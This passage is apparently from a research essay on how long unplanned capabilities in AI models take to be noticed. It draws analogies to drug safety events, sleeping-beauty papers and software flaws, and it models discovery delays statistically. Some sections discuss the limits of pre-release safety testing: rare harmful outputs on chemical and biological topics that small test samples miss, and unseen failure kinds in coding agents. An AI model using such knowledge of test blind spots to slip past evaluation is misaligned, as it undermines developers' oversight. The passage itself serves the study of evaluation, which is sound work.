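Look-back searches also produce false matches, because someone who knows what to look for will find things that resemble it. Later astronomers couldn't find one of the stars in Tycho Brahe's catalogue, and Bode thought it might be a sighting of Uranus from 1589. Together with Mayer's sighting, it gave the planet an orbit of 80 years and 8 months, close to what astronomers then expected. Better calculations in 1784 put Uranus 24 degrees from Tycho's star, and Bode withdrew the idea. Flamsteed's 1690 sighting was real but looked doubtful at first because it was more than 2 degrees from the calculated position.

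The first spring ozone readings at Halley Bay in Antarctica, in 1956, were around 300 units, which was normal there until the 1970s. Gordon Dobson, the pioneer of ozone measurement, had expected about 150 units more because he was comparing Antarctica with the Arctic, where there is more ozone in spring. Some writers still mistake this difference for the ozone hole and conclude that the hole is natural and that Dobson discovered it.

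People can miss a discovery even when they are looking for it and have the right data. In 1964 the Soviet scientists Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov were looking for evidence of radiation from the early universe, and they knew Ohm's 1961 paper. Kellermann and colleagues say the two men mistranslated the paper and attributed the extra 3 kelvin in Ohm's measurements to the atmosphere.

Confirming earlier cases also depends on what people kept. Edwin Houston, another speaker at the 1896 meeting, thought that many strange shadows on photographers' plates had probably been X-ray pictures, but nobody can check without the plates and their dates. Nobody can go back to Goodspeed's laboratory in 1890 to take another photograph, but AI researchers can run an old model again if somebody has saved a copy.

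## Delays measured across whole populations of drugs, software flaws and papers

An average of the delays behind famous discoveries would be misleading, and it could be either too high or too low. People often retell the story of a compound that sat in chemistry laboratories for half a century, but rarely that of an effect noticed right away and soon published, which pushes the average up. The average also leaves out effects that nobody has noticed yet, and this pushes it down.

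A better method is to take a whole group, such as every drug approved in a decade, and record how many turned out to have something unexpected and when it was discovered. Researchers have done this for drugs, scientific papers and flaws in software.

### Counting what nobody has found yet

Even when a group is complete, the cases nobody has noticed yet remain a problem. Suppose a company released a model five years ago with ten unplanned abilities. People noticed two after one year, two after two years and two after three years, but nobody has noticed the other four.

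The six known delays average two years. The other four are known only to be longer than five years, so statisticians call them censored. Counting each of these as exactly five years raises the average to 3.2 years, which is still too low. If every unnoticed ability has the same chance of being discovered each year, a better estimate of the average is the total time waited divided by the number of discoveries, or 32 ÷ 6 = 5.3 years. The median is three years, and it requires no assumption about the four censored delays because more than half of the abilities have already been discovered.

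With a real model, nobody would know that there were four more abilities to find. Most of the studies below have the same weakness.

### New drugs

Like AI models, new drugs reach the public after limited testing. Most of the main trials behind US approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. After approval, many more people take the drug, often for years.

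In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, the FDA had issued 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and 59 public alerts called safety communications. Three drugs had left the market for safety reasons. About a third of the 222 drugs had at least one of these events, and the median time from approval to the first event was about four years.

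That median covers only drugs found to have a problem. Many of the others presumably had no serious problem to find, but some may not have been on sale long enough, since a drug approved in late 2010 had little more than six years of follow-up. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested on rodents, cites an earlier study that looked over a longer period and found that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

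These delays end when the FDA acts, which corresponds to general recognition. A doctor may have suspected the problem well before that.

The measured delay also depends on how serious a problem has to be before it counts. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that were granted accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Later safety actions affected 69% of them, and the median time to the first was only 2.2 years. But the study also counted ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which 33 of the drugs received. Only six received a new boxed warning. Similarly, someone who counts every odd new AI skill will report shorter delays than someone who counts only the important ones.

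A new medical use for an existing drug is more like an unplanned AI capability than a harmful side effect is, because the drug could do it all along and nobody had planned it. Doctors can try such uses without waiting for the FDA, by prescribing the drug "off label". In 1998 the FDA approved 29 new drugs, and over the next five years the medical literature recorded 143 new uses for them. Practising clinicians discovered 82 of these, or 57%, without the involvement of drug companies or university researchers. This figure relies partly on the clinicians' own word that they were first, and the five-year count leaves out uses discovered later. Still, most of the recorded discoveries came from people who were using the drugs, just as users discovered GPT-3's written-out reasoning.

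Clinicians' discoveries don't necessarily spread to other doctors. In *Market Failure in the Diffusion of Clinician Developed Innovations*, von Hippel and DeMonaco found that clinicians' efforts to spread a valuable discovery work, but that most clinicians make little effort. A doctor who persuades others to adopt a new use for a drug gets little in return.

### Papers that slept

Scientific papers sometimes go almost uncited for decades and then become popular. Researchers call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22.4 million papers that had at least one citation. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below the line in between. If cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the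 height of the line and the best year is year m, the score is

B = the sum, from t = 0 to m, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets ten, scores 45. If those ten come in its twentieth year instead, it scores 95.

The scores ranged continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties. The highest, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Ke and colleagues say its citations began rising sharply in 2002. Among the top 1,000 papers, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This fits the view that the delay depends on the observers, because the people who eventually valued these papers were mostly outside their intended audience.

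But citations are a poor sign of whether anybody has noticed something. A 1901 paper by Karl Pearson, also near the top, supposedly went unnoticed until 2002. It introduced principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers. Statisticians had been using the method for decades by then, but they had not been citing Pearson.

Papers also rarely become well cited after years of neglect. In *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research*, Van Raan and Winnink (2019) looked at medical papers that averaged at most one citation a year for their first five years. About one in 800 then averaged at least five a year for the next five. For papers from around 2000, such a rise was about eight times as common after five years of neglect as after ten. The share was even smaller in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), which used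 a stricter test. Of 989,205 physics papers with no citations for five years, only 52 averaged five or more a year over the next two.

Most ignored papers probably don't merit attention, so these rates don't show how often good work has to wait. A more useful measure is the share of highly cited papers that slept first. About 290,000 medical papers came out in 2000, which puts about 29,000 in the most-cited tenth. Van Raan and Winnink found that 343 papers from that year woke after a five-year sleep, and 57% of them, or about 195, reached the top tenth. So fewer than one in 100 of the most-cited papers had slept for five years first. Including sleeps of other lengths might double that share. Readers noticed nearly all of the most-cited papers within a few years, which supports the people who expect short delays, though these figures also omit papers that were still asleep when the study ended.

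### Flaws in software

Some programming mistakes let attackers break into software. Developers usually keep a dated record of every change to their code, so researchers can work out when such a flaw was introduced. That date corresponds to when an AI capability is first present, which is usually the hardest date to establish.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,914 security flaws from 11 open-source projects. The researchers had reliable starting dates for 1,171 flaws and estimated most of the others from the change records. A flaw lasted an average of 1,501 days (about four years) from entering the code to being fixed, with a median of 1,078 days (about three years).

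The average lifetime of a flaw ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Alexopoulos and colleagues warn against ranking projects by these averages, because a flaw can't be older than the code it is in. Within a project, the type of flaw made no clear difference to how long it lasted.

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve up to about 13 years, as they would if every flaw had the same chance of discovery each year, here about 22%, however long it had been there. If AI capabilities behaved like this, five years without discovery would be no evidence that a particular hidden ability was about to be found or that it never would be. The true annual chance for software is lower than 22%, because the study includes only flaws that somebody eventually found.

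Ordinary bugs come to light sooner than security flaws. Jenny Guanni Qu of Pebblebed, a venture capital fund, analysed 125,183 bugs of all kinds in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of only 0.7 years and a maximum of 20.7. Developers found 86.5% within five years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* (2026). Alexopoulos and colleagues found that security flaws in the same kernel lasted an average of 4.7 years. The two studies used different methods, but a plausible reason for the gap is that an ordinary bug crashes a program or spoils somebody's work, while a security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker looks for it.

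Qu's study also shows how easily selection distorts such figures. She first looked only at bugs fixed in 2025, which had lasted 2.8 years on average, compared with 2.1 years once she included fixes from other years. FAUN.dev attributes the difference to survivorship bias. Fixes from a single recent year include old bugs that had survived until then, but leave out the many bugs from the same period that developers had fixed quickly.

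Another of Qu's results is probably too optimistic. The share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. But the data include only bugs that had already been fixed, so the slowest ones to be found from 2022 are missing. The 0% is also suspicious, because Qu relied on a tag that links each fix to the change that caused the bug, and kernel developers adopted it only a few years after 2010. A bug they introduced and fixed in 2010 would usually have no such link.

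### The flaws that one group kept secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, includes flaws that the public hadn't found. It uses the records of a private group that looked for security flaws and wrote exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. The group kept most of its finds secret, so Ablon and Bogart could see which ones outsiders had discovered by March 2016.

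The study analysed 127 exploits with Kaplan–Meier estimation, which can use censored cases, such as flaws that were still secret when the study ended. For each flaw that an outsider disclosed, the study took all the flaws that had stayed secret at least as long and calculated the share that stayed secret beyond that age. Multiplying these shares gives the chance of a flaw staying secret up to any given age. A censored flaw counts in every step up to its age when the study ended, then drops out.

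The median time to public discovery was 5.1 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. The better-known average of 6.9 years (margin of error 5.4 to 8.8) is less certain, because Ablon and Bogart had to assume a constant rate of discovery to fill in the rest of the curve.

This study measures the delay from when the private group found the flaw, not from when a programmer wrote it, so it shows how long the rest of the world takes to find a flaw that one skilled team already knows about. An AI laboratory that privately discovered an ability in its own public model would be in a similar position to that team.

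Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual. Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stock of flaws in a typical year, whereas a constant rate would have to be about 13% a year to produce the average life of 6.9 years. The 5.7% rate and the 6.9-year average need not agree, because the rate is a median across years and includes flaws that the survival analysis left out, but both should be treated as rough.

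The survival analysis left out flaws that developers had removed from newer versions by rewriting the code, apparently without realising they were a security problem. Of the 207 exploits in the full collection, 21 relied on such flaws. Similarly, a company can retire an AI model before anybody discovers one of its abilities. That ability is then missing from the statistics on delays because it was never discovered.

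### What a new tool does

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested whether new tools end many long delays at once. Their example was fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016. The researchers expected the average age of the flaws found to rise as fuzzers turned up old ones, then to fall once these were gone.

The researchers saw neither change in the Linux kernel. Fuzzers did find very old flaws, including two in the code for USB devices that had lasted more than 13 years. But they kept finding more of them, because each new technique reached code that earlier ones had missed. The USB code was fuzzed in 2017, and another round in 2019 still found a new batch of flaws. Most bugs that fuzzers find never enter the public catalogue of security flaws, so the study may also have missed part of the effect.

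AI models caused a more obvious surge in discovered software flaws in 2026. They found flaws that had been in widely used software for decades, and one of these models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was itself unplanned. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, a report from shortly before a September conference, attributes the surge in Linux to AI models analysing the code. Each release used to fix about 500 catalogued security flaws, but the number has been above 1,000 since version 7.0 and is now close to 2,000.

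These totals don't show how old the flaws were, and part of the rise may come from more people submitting reports. A surge of old finds would also raise the average age of the flaws being fixed, which would make discovery look slower when it had actually sped up. Suppose developers normally fix 500 flaws with an average age of four years, and a new tool adds 1,500 with an average age of eight. The overall average would rise to seven years.

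A better way of eliciting abilities could do the same for AI models. Once researchers knew to ask for written-out steps, they could try it on any older model that somebody had kept. Delays that ended this way would vary mainly because the models had different release dates, so they would be a poor measure of how hard each ability was to find.

### Which group is most like an AI model?

| Group | Measured delay | Who could notice | Checking a suspicion | Reward for finding | Time in use |
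|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Median of about 4 years to the first official safety event, where there was one | Patients and their doctors | Slow, and may need thousands of patients | Small for a doctor | Often decades |
| Scientific papers | Under 1% of the most-cited medical papers slept 5 years | Mostly specialists | Varies from an afternoon to years | A publication | Indefinite |
| Linux bugs of all kinds | Median 0.7 years | Anyone whose computer misbehaves | Usually quick | A working computer | Years |
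| Security flaws | Median 3 years from entering the code, or 5 from private discovery | Mostly people who search on purpose | Quick with the right input | Money or reputation | Years, sometimes decades |
| AI models | Few dated cases | Anyone who uses the model | Seconds per prompt, longer for a proper test | Mostly attention | Often a year or two, longer if the parameters are public |

Drugs resemble AI models in how they reach the public, but suspicions about a drug take so long to test that four years is probably too long an estimate for anything a user can check by typing. Papers are the weakest comparison because their readers have to decide whether an idea is worth building on, and citations are a poor record of that decision.

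Of the three, software flaws are the closest comparison to unplanned AI capabilities. A program, like a language model, accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, and the input that reveals a flaw or an ability may be very unusual. Anyone who has that input can usually repeat the result within minutes. The main difference is that a security flaw is fairly easy to recognise once an exploit works, while people can argue for months about whether a model has an ability or got lucky.

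An AI capability that helps or annoys people in everyday use is more like an ordinary bug, which suggests a delay of months, while one that needs an unusual prompt is more like a security flaw, which suggests years. GPT-3's written-out reasoning took 20 to 24 months to gain general recognition. That falls between the median delays for the two kinds of flaw, but a single case isn't enough to confirm the comparison.

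Far more people try odd things with a popular AI model than read the code of most software, which should shorten the delay before someone notices an unplanned capability. But companies and governments pay for security flaws, while few people earn anything by finding a harmless new skill in a chatbot. This should lengthen the delay, because fewer skilled people are searching.

A company may also replace a model within a year or two, so a seven-year delay would outlast the model in which the ability first appeared. The replacement will often have the same ability, still unnoticed.

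## How much use it takes for a rare ability to be seen and reported

A popular AI model gets far more use in a day than its developer could give it in testing, so a rare ability may not show until after release. Three numbers give a rough idea of how long people will take to notice it: p, the fraction of prompts that bring out the ability; N, the number of prompts people run each day; and r, the fraction of displays that somebody recognises and reports.

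On an average day, the ability shows N × p times, and people report N × p × r of those displays. If that comes to a quarter of a report a day, the first report takes four days on average. In general,

expected wait = 1 / (N × p × r) days

Leaving out r gives the wait until the ability is first displayed. The full formula gives the wait until somebody recognises the ability and reports it. General recognition may take much longer.

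### One rare ability

Suppose an ability appears in one prompt in ten million, and the developer tests the model with 10,000 prompts. The chance that the ability appears at least once in the test is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000, or about 0.1%.

The company then releases the model, and users send it 100 million prompts a day. The ability now appears ten times a day. If people recognise and report one display in 10,000, the first report is expected after about 10,000 displays, which still takes 1,000 days. The first display happens within hours, so nearly all of the delay comes from people not recognising or reporting the ability.

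If the company instead keeps the model for its own staff, who run 100,000 prompts a day, the ability takes about 100 days just to appear for the first time, however alert the staff are.

The largest services get much more use than this. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. The table shows the average waits for the same one-in-ten-million ability.

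| Prompts a day | First display | First report, if people report 1 display in 100 | First report, if people report 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 days | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| 100 million | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| 2.5 billion | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 40 days |

Waits vary widely around these averages. If the chance of a report is the same every day, the probability that nobody has reported the ability after t days is e^(−N × p × r × t). With an average wait of 1,000 days, there is a 10% chance that someone reports the ability in the first 105 days and a 5% chance that nobody does in the first eight years. If the company retires the model after one year, there is a 69% chance that nobody will have reported the ability by then.

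This variation also limits what anyone can learn from the fact that players recognised GPT-3's written-out reasoning within about two months. Under this model, a single wait of 60 days is compatible with an average wait of 20 to 1,170 days (90% confidence interval).

### What a clean test rules out

If a developer tests a model on n prompts and never sees an ability, they can be 95% confident only that it shows in fewer than about 3/n of prompts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the chance of missing an ability that shows in a fraction p of prompts, which is (1 − p)ⁿ and falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

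For the test of 10,000 prompts, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the rate in the example. An ability at that limit would appear 30,000 times a day if users sent 100 million prompts daily. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the developer would have to run 30 million prompts without seeing the ability.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero.

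The rule also depends on testers recognising the ability every time it appears. If they recognise it only one time in ten, the limit for the 10,000-prompt test rises to 3 in 1,000.

OpenAI researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT use, and allowed for the chance that their audit would miss rare ones (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). By the rule of three, finding nothing in that many samples would put the upper limit on how often a new kind occurs at about 0.0004%. The researchers used a limit of about 0.003%, roughly seven times higher, because they assumed that the audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

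OpenAI has tested new models before release by replaying old conversations with them. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it acknowledges that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of one million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 10%.

### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one is to produce the behaviour. A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that fails once might still succeed one time in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester who can see the probabilities the model gives each token can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear.

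Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases. If q is the highest probability among n prompts, they found that it roughly follows

−log q = C / n^k

where C and k are constants that they estimated from the ten most promising prompts in the test. Suppose that the best of 1,000 prompts has a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing the behaviour, and the tenth best has a 10⁻⁸ chance. The tenth best of 1,000 is about as good as the best of 100, so a tenfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 prompts will have a 10⁻² chance, and the best of 100,000 will have a 10⁻¹ chance. A test that showed nothing would have given warning of a prompt that works one time in ten.

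To check such forecasts, the team had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer, then used small samples of the requests to forecast the results for larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

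Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single most effective request were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Some missed by much more, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of nearly 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 235. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

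The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, but going from a test of 10,000 prompts to a single day of 100 million is a ten-thousandfold increase. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same source, whereas real users may ask for things that no tester did.

For unplanned capabilities, the biggest limitation is that a tester has to name a behaviour before measuring its probability, so these methods can't be used to discover new behaviours. The same limitation applies to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates how often models will use extreme amounts of computing resources.

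### Counting what has appeared only once

Another approach estimates how many things are still missing without identifying them. Ecologists use it for species they haven't yet seen. If many species in a survey appeared only once, the survey probably narrowly missed many more. The list is probably close to complete when nearly every species appeared dozens of times.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied this idea to the theorems and diseases that language models can name. Let n₁ be the number of items that appeared exactly once, n₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. The basic estimate of how many new items would appear in t times as many further queries is

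t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

Suppose 100 theorems appear once in a model's answers, 40 appear twice, 20 three times, 10 four times, and the rest much more often. Ignoring the common ones, a second batch of queries of the same size should produce about 70 new theorems (100 − 40 + 20 − 10). When the new batch is many times larger than the first, the later terms in this sum become enormous and alternate in sign, so Li and colleagues used a version that shrinks them.

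Researchers asked nine models to list 20 theorems 30,000 times and to list 50 diseases 3,000 times. They checked the answers against reference sources, then estimated how many items each model would name if asked 100 times as many further questions.

| Model and list | Items named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, theorems | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, theorems | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
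| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, theorems | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B, diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but 4o has the higher estimated total because a larger share of the theorems it named were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of what they know. In their theorem results, however, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total.

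When the team used part of the answers to predict the rest, the predictions closely matched the true counts. But these checks extended the data by a factor of three at most, while the totals in the table extend it by a factor of 100. At least one of DeepSeek-V3's totals must be wrong, because its estimate for theorems (241) is higher than its estimate for a broader category that includes them (203). The estimate of 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also seems implausibly low, probably because the model tends to give the same few answers to that prompt.

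Abilities are harder to count than theorems because someone has to check that each display is genuine and decide whether two displays show the same ability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it, and that their method works best for things that are easy to list and check.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) counts kinds of failure, which are closer to abilities. The researchers used about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had helped identify 538 kinds of failure. They repeatedly drew sessions at random and calculated the chance that the next one would show a kind not yet seen. That chance started at about 15% and was still just under 10% after 3,000 sessions. They also point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit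 on the expected harm from a failure that is too rare to appear in the sample but could do unlimited damage.

### When prompts and people are alike

The waiting-time formula treats each prompt as an independent try, but people often send nearly identical prompts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) finds one prompt template in as many as 81,196 of the chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public collection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) finds many repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, both within a month and from one month to the next.

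Repetition makes a clean test less informative. Suppose the developer's 10,000 prompts are really 100 questions, each in 100 slightly different wordings. If all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the developer has made only 100 independent tries, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3% instead of 0.03%. (This is the extreme case, since a small change of wording sometimes matters a great deal.)

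The effect on public use depends on whether users overlook the ability for the same reason. Suppose the 100 million daily prompts also come in groups of 100 near-copies. The one-in-ten-million ability still appears ten times a day on average, but now in bursts of 100, about ten days apart. If each user who sees it has a separate 1-in-10,000 chance of recognising and reporting it, the average wait for a report is still about 1,000 days. But if the users in a burst all overlook it for the same reason, the burst is no more likely to produce a report than a single display, and the average wait grows to 100,000 days, or 274 years. A varied group of users is therefore likely to report the ability sooner than the same number of people with the same habits and expectations.

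The company's staff run 100,000 prompts a day. When the prompts are grouped this way, the model takes an average of 10,000 days to first display the ability inside the company, instead of 100.

People widen their use of a model slowly. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A regular user sends many messages in six months, so most of them must be for kinds of task that person has already tried.

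Some abilities need a setup that nobody tries, such as an unusual tool or a very long exchange between two models. For these, p is zero, so the formula gives an infinite wait however many people use the model. But p can change suddenly when a company adds a tool or a popular app starts sending a new kind of prompt. Williams and colleagues warn that replaying old conversations may not reveal risks that come from a new model's added features.

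Since p differs from one ability to another, discoveries should come quickly at first and then slow down. Suppose half of a model's unplanned abilities have an expected wait of 10 days and the other half 10,000 days. After 100 days, users will have found almost all of the first half and about 1% of the second. The lack of new discoveries after that could look like evidence that nothing is left to find.

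### Striking tricks and subtle skills

The hardest number to estimate is r, because nobody counts the displays that people ignore. Feedback buttons give a rough indication of how rarely users report anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, found that developers seldom used its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The researchers therefore also analysed the sentiment of developers' ordinary messages, and rated only about 0.03% of them as extremely positive. Users can be pleased with a good answer without recognising a new ability, so the true r could be much lower.

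The amount of use needed also depends on what the ability is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, cautions that people may be more likely to rate answers that were notably helpful or bad. If a model suddenly writes a working computer game, its user might show it to friends. A slight improvement in guessing a writer's age from their spelling may appear in thousands of answers without anyone remarking on it.

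In the example with 100 million prompts a day, if one in 100 users who saw a striking trick reported it, the first report would take ten days. For a subtle skill that appeared just as often but that only one user in a million reported, it would take 274 years. Only a planned test or an automated search of the transcripts is likely to find the subtle skill sooner.

Once somebody posts a discovery, other users copy it, and both p and r rise. If one prompt in a million successfully repeats the trick, 100 million daily prompts will include 100 deliberate displays on top of the ten accidental ones. The people making them also know what to look for. Copying can therefore make a rare ability well known within days, but only among people who see the post.

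## Unplanned abilities in AI models and the dates they were found

Developers rarely record when a model first gained an ability, so most delays are counted from the day they announced or released the model. The longest well-dated delay is for GPT-3's written-out reasoning, which was not generally recognized for 20 to 24 months. The shortest seems to be for a later OpenAI model's skill at chess, which a user reported on the day of release. The true delays are somewhat longer, because each model had existed inside the company for a while before it was announced or released.

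### Chess on the first day

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model for following written instructions, on 18 September 2023. By 23:27 UTC that day, Slatton (2023) had tweeted that it could play chess at an Elo rating of around 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player.

Slatton used text to play the model against Stockfish, a chess program. He typed the start of a game record in the notation that chess databases use, made it look like a game between grandmasters, and let the model supply the next move. He then typed in Stockfish's reply and continued the game this way. The model beat Stockfish at level 4, which he rated at 1700, and lost to level 5, which he rated at 2000. Another user automated the process and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

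Slatton had earlier tested GPT-4 at chess, using prompts with long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning. He expected the model to play at a rating of about 1000, but it lost badly to an engine that searched only one move ahead. Another user advised him to drop the extra material in the prompt and give the model little more than a list of moves. Step-by-step reasoning had helped GPT-3 with arithmetic, but here it was part of the approach that failed.

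*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) shows that casual testing could also have missed the ability. The model continues a game record in a plausible way, which usually means playing well, because most games posted online are good ones. When Carlini played the "Bongcloud", a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second move, the model moved its own king out too. He also gave it puzzles in which two different histories led to the same position, and it did only half as well when the earlier moves were legal but absurd. Someone who tested it by playing silly moves would therefore have underrated it.

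The delay of a few hours is misleading because older models could already play chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post from before the release, reported that ChatGPT played at a rating of around 1000 when prompted correctly, although it was notorious for illegal moves. Boris Power of OpenAI had also rated GPT-4 at about 1800, without publishing any evidence. Slatton believed him after seeing the new model play, and suspected that GPT-4 had played badly in his own tests because of the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

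If Power was right, the ability existed by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and users took at least six months to notice it. They couldn't have found it much sooner, because OpenAI offered the public only the chatbot version.

The chess ability may not have been unplanned either. Willison (2024) quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper stating that GPT-4's training text included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Whoever chose those games presumably expected the model to learn some chess. People were still finding better ways to prompt models to play chess more than a year after Slatton's tweet. Willison describes experiments from November 2024 in which models played much better after seeing three examples of valid moves. Having them repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one also seemed to help.

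### Web pages and holiday photographs

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened the model to selected outsiders in June. The model's ability to write web pages surfaced in July, when one of those outsiders, Sharif Shameem, posted a video of a tool that turned a plain description of a page into working code.

Dario Amodei was probably referring to this tweet in his remark about GPT-3 and websites, which Matuschak (2023) also quotes in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. OpenAI already knew that the model could write Python, so it missed only what a user might do with that ability. The surprise was therefore milder than the usual accounts suggest.

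Guessing where a photograph was taken is a similar case. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that can crop and enlarge parts of an image as it works, on 16 April 2025. Within days, users were giving it ordinary photographs and asking for their locations. Ten days after the release, Willison called watching it guess "surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining" in a piece listed in Gwern's directory.

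In 2023, OpenAI tested an image-reading version of GPT-4 on naming the city in a photograph. In April 2025, news spread that o3 had become good enough at this to be alarming. Users could check o3's guesses at once, because they knew where they had taken the pictures.

### Abilities the developers found themselves

The earliest find on this list was inside the model, where users couldn't have found it. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network at OpenAI for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They hoped that the 4,096 numbers the network used to keep track of the text would also help sort reviews into positive and negative. The numbers did help, so that result doesn't count as unplanned.

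OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes feeding a model's 4,096 internal numbers into a simple classifier with a penalty for using too many of them. The team noticed that the classifier used "surprisingly few", and when they looked closer, they found a single number that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A cutoff on that number alone sorted 92.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096. The team could also make the model write positive or negative reviews by fixing the number at a positive or negative value.

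OpenAI published the finding on 6 April 2017 without saying when training ended. The network's design dates from 2016, so the delay was at most a little over a year, and more likely weeks.

Researchers at Google DeepMind expected that a video model might handle many visual tasks it wasn't trained for, as language models had done with text. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025), they gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced contained the answer. For a maze, for example, the video should show something moving along a legal path to the exit. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts.

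Wiedemer and colleagues published their paper in September 2025, four months after Google announced Veo 3 and two months after Google released it. They also tested its predecessor, Veo 2, which solved 14% of the same mazes. Google had announced Veo 2 in December 2024, so a weak form of the maze-solving ability had existed for at least nine months by the time the paper came out.

A language model rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues say that the solutions to some tasks probably came from the language model. They treat the two as one system, which is reasonable for assessing what the product can do, but less so for dating an ability of the video model itself.

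Anthropic recognised Claude Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software before any general release. It announced the model in April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations because of this skill. The company said it hadn't trained the model specifically for this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

It is less clear how much of Mythos' cyber ability was new. Epoch AI's review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in discovering them. *SoK* (2026), which dates AI's progress in this kind of security work, reports that the first system reached a high level at finding and confirming flaws in June 2025, or in August if only results with checkable details or independent confirmation count.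 Either way, security researchers were measuring this ability well before Mythos, which helps explain why people noticed the jump quickly.

### A proof on a Monday afternoon

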